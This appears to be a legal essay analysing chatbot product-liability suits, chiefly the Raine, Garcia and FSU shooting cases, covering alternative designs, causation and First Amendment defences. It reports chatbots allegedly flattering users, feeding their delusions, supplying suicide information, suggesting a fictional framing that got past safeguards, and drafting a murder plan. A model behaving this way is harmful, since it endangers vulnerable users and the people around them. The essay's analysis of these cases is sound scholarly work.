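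A company can also keep its main model unchanged and route risky conversations to one that handles them better, as OpenAI began doing in 2025. The benefit depends on both the second model and the detector that identifies risky conversations. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide, and the older version succeeded 77% of the time and the newer one 91%. As a rough estimate from those results, a detector that sent 95% of these conversations from the older version to the newer one would have reduced the failure rate from 23% to 9.7%. A detector that caught only half of them would have reduced it to 16%.

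A user whom the detector flags by mistake still gets an answer, perhaps a slower one or one in a different tone. A company can therefore accept many more false alarms when it routes conversations than when it ends them. Routing does raise the question of why the company didn't give everyone the better model. OpenAI could legitimately cite expense under Barker, but it would have to prove it.

### Retraining against sycophancy

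Sycophancy is harder to fix because it can affect almost any reply. A developer can drop a reward signal that favours agreeable answers, add one that penalises agreement with false statements, and refuse to release a version that does badly on a sycophancy test. OpenAI had no such launch test in April 2025 but could have created one with existing methods.

It is less clear how much sycophancy a developer would have to remove. In the mathematical study of a perfectly rational user, any amount of sycophancy made false certainty more likely, so halving the sycophancy would leave some of the risk. That could still satisfy section 2(b), which requires only a reduction in risk.

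The main drawback of training a model to disagree more is that it may also disagree with people who are right. Suppose users make 1,000 factual assertions, of which 800 are true and 200 false, and the chatbot goes along with 40% of the false ones. Retraining cuts that to 20% but also makes the chatbot wrongly dispute an extra 5% of the true ones. It now endorses 40 fewer falsehoods and disputes 40 more truths. The harms are probably unequal, because someone wrongly corrected about the capital of Australia loses a minute, while someone whose paranoia the chatbot confirms may be harmed much more. Even so, a test that counted only the 40 falsehoods would miss the harm from the 40 additional disputes.

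Sympathy is harder to measure. A recently bereaved user may want comfort rather than an assessment of whether she is right to blame herself. If retraining makes the chatbot colder to her, that is a loss that standard tests of accuracy or refusal would miss.

### Limiting memory, session length and human-like behaviour

Limits on memory and session length are easy to specify because they are software settings. OpenAI could have turned memory off by default or started a new conversation after a set number of replies.

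A session limit would help most if safety declines as a conversation grows. In the earlier example, a chatbot's failure rate rises from 0.05% to 1% after 100 replies. Stopping the conversation there, instead of letting it run to 200, would cut the chance of at least one failure from 65% to 4.9%. A user could open a new chat, but the chance across two separate conversations of 100 replies would still be only 9.5%, provided that the second carries nothing over from the first.

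Memory can undermine that proviso by carrying details from one conversation into the next, but it can also protect people. Without it, a chatbot may treat a question about a medicine as routine even though the user talked of suicide the night before. The safety summaries that OpenAI has tested work by keeping such earlier warning signs in view. A lawyer who proposes less memory therefore has to specify what the chatbot should forget. The strongest version of that proposal would keep warning signs and discard the intimate details that the chatbot uses to build rapport, though the company would then be storing the most sensitive information. A strict session limit would burden programmers and novelists more than most users, because they often need long conversations.

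A less human-like chatbot would not claim to have feelings or urge people to stay. Mock and colleagues' safety prompt worked especially well on emotional dependence, so a developer may be able to achieve much of this without retraining. However, the experiment used simulated teenagers and measured whether the replies met the researchers' criteria, so it couldn't show whether real teenagers would have become less attached.

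Removing human mannerisms also reduces some products' usefulness more than others'. ChatGPT can still help with algebra if it never claims to be lonely. On Character.AI, the main attraction is talking to an invented person, so the company could argue that removing the mannerisms would create a different product rather than a safer design of the same one.

### Checking users' ages

A company can check users' ages by asking for identity documents or by estimating age from how people write. It can then give minors a restricted version or deny them access.

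Age-estimation software mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose 8% of a million users are minors, and the software identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults. It would restrict 72,000 minors and 46,000 adults, and miss 8,000 minors. Adults could prove their age with a document, but they would give up some privacy, and some would prefer to leave.

An age check prevents harm only if the teenage version is safer, and Common Sense Media's poor assessment of ChatGPT for Teens suggests that companies can't assume it is. The more relevant alternative for the Raines is a rule for acting on an age the user has already disclosed, because ChatGPT had stored Adam's age. Such a rule wouldn't require estimating anyone's age and would misclassify only people who had lied or joked about theirs.

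### Ways to prove that a safer model was possible

In Barker, the evidence about alternative designs came largely from comparisons with other machines. The Supreme Court of California described testimony that a competitor sold a high-lift loader with stabilising arms as an optional extra. The manufacturer's expert replied that this loader could lift to 40 feet, while Barker's could lift to 32, and that no competing loader with a reach similar to Barker's had the arms. Lawyers in chatbot cases can likewise point to safety features in competing products, and defendants will reply that those products have different capabilities and that more similar ones lack the features.

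When a company has made its model worse, the earlier version is excellent evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in late April 2025 had already served the public, so it was clearly feasible. Anyone harmed during the few days the sycophantic update was live could cite that version. This argument doesn't help the Raines, because Adam died before the update and had probably been using the version that OpenAI later restored.

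GPT-5's improvement is evidence that better replies to suicidal users were possible by October 2025. To show that they were possible the previous spring, an expert would have to explain which methods produced the improvement and whether OpenAI could have used them then. A new model can differ from an old one in size, data and training, so the improvement may have come from a change that was not practical at the time.

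A competitor's model avoids the problem of dates if it was on sale when the injury happened. If a rival's chatbot reliably refused the requests that ChatGPT granted in March 2025, OpenAI could hardly argue that the technology to refuse them didn't exist at the time. But the rival may have refused many harmless requests too, so a fair comparison would test both chatbots on ordinary conversations. Industry practice can also favour the defendant. The defendants in Barker pointed out that no transmission made for that type of vehicle had a "park" position, and OpenAI could make the same argument about any safeguard that no major chatbot had in early 2025.

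The most direct evidence would come from changing the model. An expert would take the version the injured person used, alter one thing, and give both copies the same conversation up to the point where the harmful reply appeared. Because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, she would have to run each copy many times. If the original gave a dangerous reply in 300 of 1,000 runs and the altered copy in 20, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Rare failures need far more runs. She would need about 6,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a copy fails less than once in 2,000.

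This method has a weakness that crash tests don't. Once the altered copy gives a better reply, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits, because the user's next message was a response to the old reply. The expert can test each reply separately, using the original conversation up to that point, but that conversation may include hundreds of bad replies that the altered copy might never have written. She can instead have another model play the user, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, but the simulated user may not respond as the person who died would have.

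Retraining raises a further difficulty because changing one tendency can shift others. A copy retrained never to discuss suicide methods might also stop answering a nurse's questions about overdoses. An expert therefore needs to test the copy on ordinary requests and other dangers, as well as the danger at issue, before calling it a reasonable alternative. The cleanest comparison leaves the trained model untouched and changes only the system prompt or the rule for handling flagged messages. It also costs the least, which is one reason plaintiffs may prefer to challenge those parts of the system.

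All of this depends on OpenAI having kept the old version, with its system prompt and settings, and on the plaintiffs getting access to it. A scholar cited in Aubin warned that the cost of proving an alternative design could make smaller cases uneconomic. Coordination reduces that problem in San Francisco, where families can share one set of experiments on GPT-4o.

### Using later fixes as evidence

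If a company improves its product after an injury, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars the plaintiff from using the improvement to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule applies to measures that would have made the injury less likely. The idea is that companies might hesitate to fix dangers if every fix became evidence against them.

The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. Federal judges usually don't apply it to improvements by other companies, so a plaintiff can usually still present a competitor's new safeguard as evidence. The plaintiff can also use the defendant's later fix for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that. If OpenAI told a federal jury that better handling of long conversations was impossible in early 2025, the plaintiff might be able to introduce evidence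 that OpenAI later achieved it. The company would be safer conceding feasibility and arguing about costs.

California's rule, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, is narrower. It excludes later fixes as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" and doesn't mention defective products. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), a man was hurt when his vehicle plunged into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox housing. The manufacturer had later switched to malleable iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because strict liability doesn't require proof of negligence. The court also doubted that excluding such evidence would do much to encourage repairs by mass producers, which were unlikely to risk many more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence of a repair out of one case.

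Whether a jury hears about a fix can therefore depend on the court. Suzanne Adams's estate is suing in state court. The estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, is suing in federal court, which will normally follow the federal rule even when state law governs the claim. On strict liability, the state jury could hear about improvements made to ChatGPT after the two deaths in August 2025, but the federal jury generally could not unless OpenAI contested feasibility. Both juries could hear about the April rollback because it came before the deaths.

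Ault gives the San Francisco families another reason to argue for strict liability. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service and allows only negligence claims, section 1151 will bar the families from using most of OpenAI's later improvements, including GPT-5's better replies to people in crisis, to prove fault.

### Gilead and safer products that the company held back

If OpenAI's records showed that it had a safer model in early 2025 and chose not to release it, the dispute would resemble one about medicines that the California Supreme Court decided on 3 August 2026. Groban (2026) wrote for five of the seven judges in that case, *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*.

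Gilead Sciences began selling an HIV drug called TDF in 2001. It was also studying a related compound, TAF, which it had given to 20 of the 30 people in a two-week trial. Gilead stopped that work in 2004, resumed it in 2010 and won approval for TAF in 2015. Patients who suffered kidney, bone or tooth damage from TDF alleged that Gilead had known TAF was safer and had delayed it to make as much money as possible from its patents. Gilead denied both claims. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective but sued for negligence, arguing that Gilead should have brought out TAF sooner.

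The court ruled for Gilead, holding that a drug manufacturer owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to market a possibly safer one. Groban reasoned that nobody can know from early trials that a drug is safer, since most candidates that look promising at that stage later fail. Years of further trials, a decision by the federal drug regulator and a choice by each patient's doctor came between Gilead's decision and a patient's injury. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work would cost about $100 million. The court also feared that liability would discourage companies from studying backup drugs at all, because a good early result could be used against them in court.

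Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero agreed with the outcome but would have gone further and held that a manufacturer is never liable in negligence for a product without a defect. Justice Kelli Evans dissented. She thought the ordinary duty of care should apply when a company knows it has a significantly safer and equally effective drug.

The decision threatens the chatbot cases less than it may appear to, because the families' main contention is that GPT-4o was defective. Groban expressly left plaintiffs free to argue that an existing drug was negligently designed because a better design was available. An unreleased model could therefore be valuable evidence that GPT-4o was defective. But if the families fail to prove a defect, they probably can't recover on the ground that OpenAI was slow to release something better.

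OpenAI insists that ChatGPT is a service, which complicates its defense here. The court's doubts about liability without a defect came from decades of cases about manufacturers and their products. If ChatGPT isn't a product, those cases don't obviously apply, and OpenAI would face California's general duty of reasonable care without plaintiffs first having to prove a defect. It could still ask for an exception on policy grounds, as Gilead did.

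It is uncertain whether OpenAI would get a similar ruling. The court declined to decide the question for other industries, though it expressed concern about carmakers facing lawsuits for not offering automatic braking sooner. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's analysis, *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, the reasoning depends heavily on the fact that the drug TAF had not completed large-scale human testing or won approval. A chatbot needs no federal approval before release and no doctor to prescribe it, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. There are therefore far fewer steps between withholding a safer model and harming a user than there are with a drug.

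Other parts of the reasoning apply well to AI. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, and one that scores better on a suicide test may be worse at something nobody has measured. Groban asked whether a drug counts as "invented" when a chemist first thinks of it, when a laboratory makes it, or after it has been tested in people. A court would have the same trouble with an experimental version of GPT-4o. The plaintiffs' position would be much stronger if OpenAI had finished a model, put it through every launch test and then held it back for commercial reasons. The court left that situation largely open, stressing that the patients were asking for more than a duty to market a drug that was already developed and approved.

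Groban wrote in the opinion that courts judge product defects on the scientific evidence available when the company distributed the product. OpenAI may quote this remark, even on the ordinary design claims, to keep out evidence of what researchers learned after 2025. But the remark is hard to reconcile with Barker, which lets jurors use hindsight, and the case he cited for it was about warnings.

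### When the only safer design is to exclude some users

Every alternative design discussed so far would still give the injured person a chatbot. But the evidence might show that none of these designs works well enough for some group, perhaps children under 13 or people with a history of psychosis, and that the only effective precaution is not to serve that group.

A company would say that not selling a product isn't an alternative design. Courts have generally been unwilling to call a whole category of product defective, such as alcohol or swimming pools, just because some people will always be hurt by it. Texas law protects sellers of familiar consumables commonly known to be unsafe, such as butter and oysters. Section 2(b) has an exception for designs so dangerous and so useless that no reasonable person who knew the facts would choose them, but a chatbot that helps millions of people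 with their work won't fall within it.

Whether an adults-only version counts as a reasonable alternative design depends on how the product is defined. If the product is ChatGPT as a whole, the adults-only version is an ordinary alternative design that adds an age check and keeps nearly all of the product's usefulness. In Garcia, Judge Conway readily treated the absence of age checks as a design choice. If the product is the chatbot as supplied to teenagers, the adults-only version eliminates its usefulness, and a Texas plaintiff would have trouble arguing that the safer design doesn't substantially impair utility.

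Excluding people by vulnerability is harder than excluding them by age, which a document can confirm. A company could identify people at risk of psychosis or suicide only by collecting medical information or monitoring what they write, and these people may already rely on the chatbot by the time their messages reveal the danger. Some people at risk would also be worse off without the chatbot.

Under Aubin, a company can lose even when it had no safer version to sell. A Florida jury could find that a chatbot fell short of what parents expected without identifying a design that would have met those expectations. In California, the risk-benefit test would require OpenAI to prove that serving the group in question did enough good to justify the harm. Good results among adults, or on average across all users, would not prove this.

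## Whether the design caused the harm

A family can prove that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI could have built something safer, and still lose if the defect didn't cause the injury. The European Union's new liability rules let courts presume causation in some cases, but American plaintiffs generally have to prove it, even under Barker.

When a kettle's lid falls off and boiling water burns the owner, the proof is usually short. A chatbot's words do physical harm mainly through what somebody does after reading them, so a plaintiff has to establish three things:

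1. The safer design would have changed the chatbot's replies.
2. Different replies would have changed what the person did.
3. The connection between the design and the harm is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible.

Experts can test a chatbot's replies, but they cannot observe what would have happened to the person if the design had been different. Deciding whether the design is closely enough connected to the harm is partly a judgement about who ought to bear the loss.

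### But-for cause, substantial factor and superseding cause

Something is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. This test gives an odd result when two careless campers each start a fire, the fires merge and a house burns down. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither is a but-for cause.

California courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, cites Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991) for the test and expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI. In Mitchell, a 12-year-old boy drowned on an outing with a friend's family. Jurors found the family careless but decided that their carelessness was not the "proximate cause"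 of his death. The California Supreme Court thought the word "proximate" might have led jurors to look only for the nearest cause.

Under this test, OpenAI can't escape liability just by showing that depression also contributed to a death. But a family still loses if the person would have died even without the defect, except in rare cases like the two fires.

A superseding cause is a later event so independent of the defendant's wrong, or so hard to foresee, that the defendant is no longer responsible. If a man throws boiling water from the kettle at his neighbour, the missing lid catch may have made the attack easier, but a court would probably hold only the man responsible.

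### Whether a safer design would have changed the reply

The plaintiff must prove her claim is more likely than not true, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose experts find that unsafe replies occur in 20% of a certain kind of conversation under the design OpenAI shipped and in 8% under the alternative. In 1,000 such conversations, the alternative would cut the number with unsafe replies from 200 to 80, avoiding 120 of the 200, or 60%. If nothing sets the plaintiff's conversation apart from the other 199, the alternative would probably have prevented the unsafe reply she received.

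If the alternative's failure rate is 12%, it avoids only 80 of the 200, or 40%, and her proof fails. In general, the share avoided is

(*s* − *a*) / *s*

where *s* is the failure rate of the shipped design and *a* is that of the alternative. The share exceeds one half only if the alternative more than halves the failure rate. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit applied similar arithmetic under California law to Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that two families blamed for birth defects. The judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

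The formula assumes that the alternative fails only in conversations where the shipped design also fails. If the two designs tend to fail in different conversations, the alternative avoids more of the original failures. If their failures were unrelated, an alternative with a 12% failure rate would have replied safely in 88% of the conversations that went wrong. The 40% is therefore a minimum, and the experts would argue about how much the failures overlap. Replaying the plaintiff's own conversation on both versions would be better evidence than any average failure rate.

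### Whether a different reply would have changed what the person did

A model's failure rate can't show how a person would have responded to a better reply. Suppose jurors think there is a 60% chance that the alternative design would have replied safely, and a 70% chance that a safe reply would have kept the user alive. The chance that both are true is 42%. If the first figure stayed at 60%, the second would have to exceed 83% to bring the family's overall probability above one half. Judges don't usually tell jurors to multiply the probabilities, but a defence expert can show them the calculation.

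California courts don't award partial compensation for a lost chance of survival. In Bromme v. Pavitt (1992), which Ayanian also cites, an appeals court held that a less than even chance that a late cancer diagnosis caused the patient's death was not enough for liability.

OpenAI could argue that someone determined to die would have found another source of information or encouragement. Families could partly answer this with research showing that suicidal crises often pass. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, often decades later. But physically stopping someone is a much stronger intervention than refusing to answer a question, and it alerts other people to the danger.

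The best evidence about a particular person is usually the saved conversations and what the person did and wrote elsewhere. Mathias Habib, the Lebanese 15-year-old whose family is suing OpenAI, wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind" suffers in the presence of man. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life lived well, came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The shared wording suggests that the conversations affected how Mathias saw himself, unless he brought the idea to ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence that he would have lived if the conversations had not happened.

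### Studies of how chatbots affect people

Studies showing that a design choice harms users in general would help plaintiffs. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 adults. Seven of the researchers were at MIT and four at OpenAI. They asked participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

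People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. However, participants chose how long to spend, so someone whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more, in which case loneliness caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

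The random assignment gives better evidence that design affects use. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, those with either voice reported less dependence than those using text, which doesn't fit a simple theory that a more human-like chatbot makes people dependent. Adjusting for time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, though, because the voices changed how long people talked.

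A lawyer could make little use of this trial in a suicide case. The participants' average age was 40, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas Adam Raine was allegedly sending hundreds of messages a day by the end. The trial's main outcomes did not include suicidal thoughts or delusions.

Later in 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing a single design decision. In trials with about 3,500 people, they adjusted a model internally to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, but a month of use did not clearly benefit users' psychological health. OpenAI could cite a more favourable trial from the same year, in which Michael Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. The symptoms of those with access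 improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations for safety, so the trial is weak evidence about people using ChatGPT alone at night.

The evidence on severe illness comes mainly from medical records and case reports. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The search probably missed cases, because clinicians had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. It also covered only people already receiving psychiatric care, and it had no comparison group to show how they would have fared without chatbots.

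Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. But she was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered on antipsychotic medication, then relapsed after stopping it, restarting the stimulant and going back to long chatbot sessions. Her doctors couldn't separate the effects of these changes.

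A large number of such cases would not by itself prove that chatbots cause suicide. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 9,500 of ChatGPT's 67.7 million weekly American users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on their risk. Some of them would have discussed their plans with it, and heavy users may already be at higher risk.

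### Suicide as the user's own act

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. The law firm Tyson & Mendes expected OpenAI to rely on this rule against the Raines. Courts made exceptions that allowed liability for hospitals and jails, which have people in their care, and for wrongdoers who caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse to commit suicide.

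In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court distinguished intentional from careless conduct. Someone who deliberately causes serious mental distress can be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in the victim's suicide, even if the victim could have stopped himself. If the conduct was only careless, the defendant isn't liable when the victim could have controlled the act. To hold OpenAI to the rule for intentional conduct, a plaintiff would have to prove that the company intended the distress, not only that it chose its design deliberately.

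The Raines can argue that Tate shouldn't govern a product claim when the danger of suicide is what makes the design defective. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unguarded can't call his suicide a superseding cause, because guarding him was meant to prevent it. OpenAI could reply that it isn't a hospital. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide, although they had talked with him about his problems. But as Tyson & Mendes point out, the Raines accuse OpenAI of creating a danger, not just of failing to rescue someone from one.

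Criminal courts have accepted that words can cause a suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter because she had told her boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he hesitated. The state's highest court upheld the conviction. Carter knew what he was doing at the time and had a close relationship with him, so the case applies better to a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself than to one that only answers his questions.

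The wrongful death claim in Garcia survived the motion to dismiss (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025), but the parties settled before Megan Garcia had to prove that the app caused her son's suicide.

### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Its main arguments were that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had misused it.

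Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could weigh heavily in deciding whether he would have died without ChatGPT. They don't excuse OpenAI if its design made him worse, because a defendant is generally responsible for the harm it causes even when the injured person was already vulnerable. Plaintiffs may make their own illness central to the case, as a man with bipolar disorder does in a suit covered by Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Severe illness can weaken a plaintiff's argument on but-for cause, since the harm might have happened anyway. It can also help the plaintiff on superseding cause, since a very ill person's act looks less like a free choice.

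The referrals are harder to assess without the full transcripts. According to Fortune (2025), the Raines say the chatbot often failed to offer crisis resources. Their counts of suicide mentions, 1,275 by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, are weak evidence because chatbots write much longer messages than teenagers do. The 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged are a better comparison. Even if every referral was a reply to a flagged message, as many as 276 flagged messages would have received no referral.

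The referrals also affect which safer design the Raines should propose. If Adam ignored 100 suggestions to seek help, more of them might not have saved him. The family has a stronger argument that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss methods or that OpenAI should have alerted his parents. Matthew and Maria Raine can testify about what they would have done after an alert, which is less speculative than predicting how their son would have responded to a different reply.

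To argue misuse, OpenAI cites three rules in its terms. Gizmodo reports that Adam needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and that the terms prohibit using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer called the company's response "disturbing".

In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rule against self-harm is evidence that the company foresaw this kind of misuse. Evading safeguards could count against Adam more heavily, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself told him it could discuss suicide for fiction.

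Misuse that doesn't defeat the claim can still reduce the damages. If jurors valued the family's loss at $10 million and held Adam 30% responsible, the Raines would receive $7 million. Florida's rule is harsher. Since 2023, the state has generally barred anyone more than 50% responsible for their own harm from recovering damages, including in product cases. A Florida family could prove that a chatbot's design contributed to a suicide and still receive nothing if jurors held the person who died more than 50% responsible.

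### Crimes against other people

In the Florida State University case, nobody can blame the victim. Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting. According to Claims Journal's *Family of Florida Mass Shooting Victim Suing OpenAI* (2026), she alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the attack, asked ChatGPT about mass shootings, how deadly his weapons were and when the student union was busiest. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

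OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an opinion piece, calls the answers neutral and says that the questions were not obviously murderous. In the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, Joshi asks the court to consider the questions "cumulatively" and says that together they suggested a plan to attack the university.

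A few alarming questions are much easier to pick out after a shooting. Reporters at the Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages that Ikner and ChatGPT exchanged over about 13 months, according to Orlando Weekly. But software can read them all, and OpenAI could have designed its system to consider them together.

Joshi also has to show that a safer design would have prevented the attack. Refusing to say when the student union was busy might have achieved little, because a student could see that for himself. According to PBS, she also proposes a system for alerting someone that the police might need to investigate. That could have saved her husband, but only if OpenAI had recognised the plan and reported it in time, and the police had then stopped it. If each step had a 70% chance of success if the earlier steps had succeeded, the overall chance would be 34%.

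People generally have no duty to control a stranger or warn his victims. Therapists are the best-known exception. In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that they must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A company can also have a duty if it helped create the danger. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), the same court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led teenagers to race across Los Angeles and force another driver off the road.

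Florida's Supreme Court went further in Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), allowing a woman to sue a shop that sold a rifle to her drunk former boyfriend, who then shot her. His crime did not automatically relieve the shop of responsibility, because an obviously drunk buyer is the sort of person who might misuse a gun. OpenAI is in a stronger position than the shop was if Ikner gave no comparable sign of danger. It can also cite James v. Meow Media, in which the judges thought the Kentucky killer's reaction to games and films was too unusual for their makers to foresee, and treated his violence as a superseding cause.

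In October 2026 OpenAI asked the Florida court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company denies both that it is liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is a product. Joshi is separately fighting OpenAI's free-speech defence.

The argument that OpenAI couldn't have known is weaker where its staff had already noticed the user. OpenAI has acknowledged that months before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, it banned an account belonging to the shooter, but did not tell the police at the time because it saw no imminent threat. Families of the victims are suing. The argument may also be weaker where the chatbot's replies reveal the plan. A suit covered by Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her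 husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him.

The estate of Suzanne Adams also relies on her son's delusions. It could argue that his violence resulted from beliefs ChatGPT had strengthened, and so was not an independent choice that supersedes OpenAI's responsibility. It would still need evidence that he would have acted differently with a less agreeable chatbot. That is hard to show because people with delusions often keep them when others disagree.

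## Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech, with a few exceptions. If it covers a chatbot's replies, a family could lose even after proving that a defective design caused a death. Companies therefore raise this defence early. In Garcia, Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to dismiss every claim on this ground.

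The defence has four premises:

1. A chatbot's output is speech that somebody has a right to make or receive.
2. An award of damages for that output is a government restriction on speech.
3. None of the exceptions, such as the one for incitement, applies.
4. Calling the claim a complaint about design doesn't change what the court would be punishing.

A plaintiff needs to defeat only one of the four premises. Even if all four are true, a court could uphold an award that passes strict scrutiny, though few restrictions on speech do. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling reason for the restriction and the least restrictive means of achieving its purpose.

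### What Conway decided about speech in Garcia

Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech "regardless of its source" (reply brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). Garcia argued that the company couldn't assert its users' rights and that the output wasn't speech.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. People normally can't assert someone else's rights in court, but judges often let sellers assert those of their customers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor argue that Oklahoma discriminated against young men by allowing women to buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, because Garcia's suit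 would restrict what its users could receive.

The company still had to show that there was speech for them to receive. It compared its characters to video game characters, and chats with them to conversations on social media. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children because games, like books, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Court treated a social media company's selection of other people's posts as expression. Conway answered that the company had to explain how a chatbot resembled these media, and that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

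Garcia also argued that speech requires an intention to express something. The company replied that courts apply that test only to conduct, such as burning a flag, to decide whether it is enough like speech. Conway agreed about the test's purpose but reasoned that if conduct has to be expressive to count as speech, then speech itself must be expressive.

To decide whether the output was expressive, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody. Barrett thought that an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out its owners' expressive choice. But she asked whether a human being would have made any expressive choice if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determined what was hateful. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to this second example and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that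 stage that it was speech.

Conway did not hold that chatbot output is not speech. Tech Justice Law goes further than her order in calling the output unprotected because it lacks human intention. Conway did not rule on whether the company had its own speech rights, because the defendants had invoked only their users' rights. She also did not decide how strictly a court should review a restriction on chatbot output. Garcia had argued for intermediate scrutiny at most, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest and fit that interest reasonably closely.

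Barrett's question is partly about what the developers chose and what they left to the model, so evidence could have changed the answer. Youth groups had asked Conway not to dismiss the case before discovery, according to Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Conway refused an immediate appeal and the parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

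### The criticism of the ruling

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) points out that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment's implications "might" differ for some algorithms. FIRE also objects that Conway ignored the developers, who choose the training material and reward certain answers, and the users, who steer the conversation with their own words.

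FIRE warns that if AI output is not speech, the government could forbid chatbots from criticising officials or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen from answers about history. This is a good reason to give chatbot output some protection, but it doesn't show that it deserves as much protection as a newspaper.

FIRE adds that people have sued AI companies for defamation, which requires a false statement. It argues that if a chatbot's words aren't speech, they can't defame anyone. This creates a difficulty for plaintiffs generally, although a court could treat a chatbot's sentence as a statement under defamation law without deciding that anyone had a constitutional right to make it.

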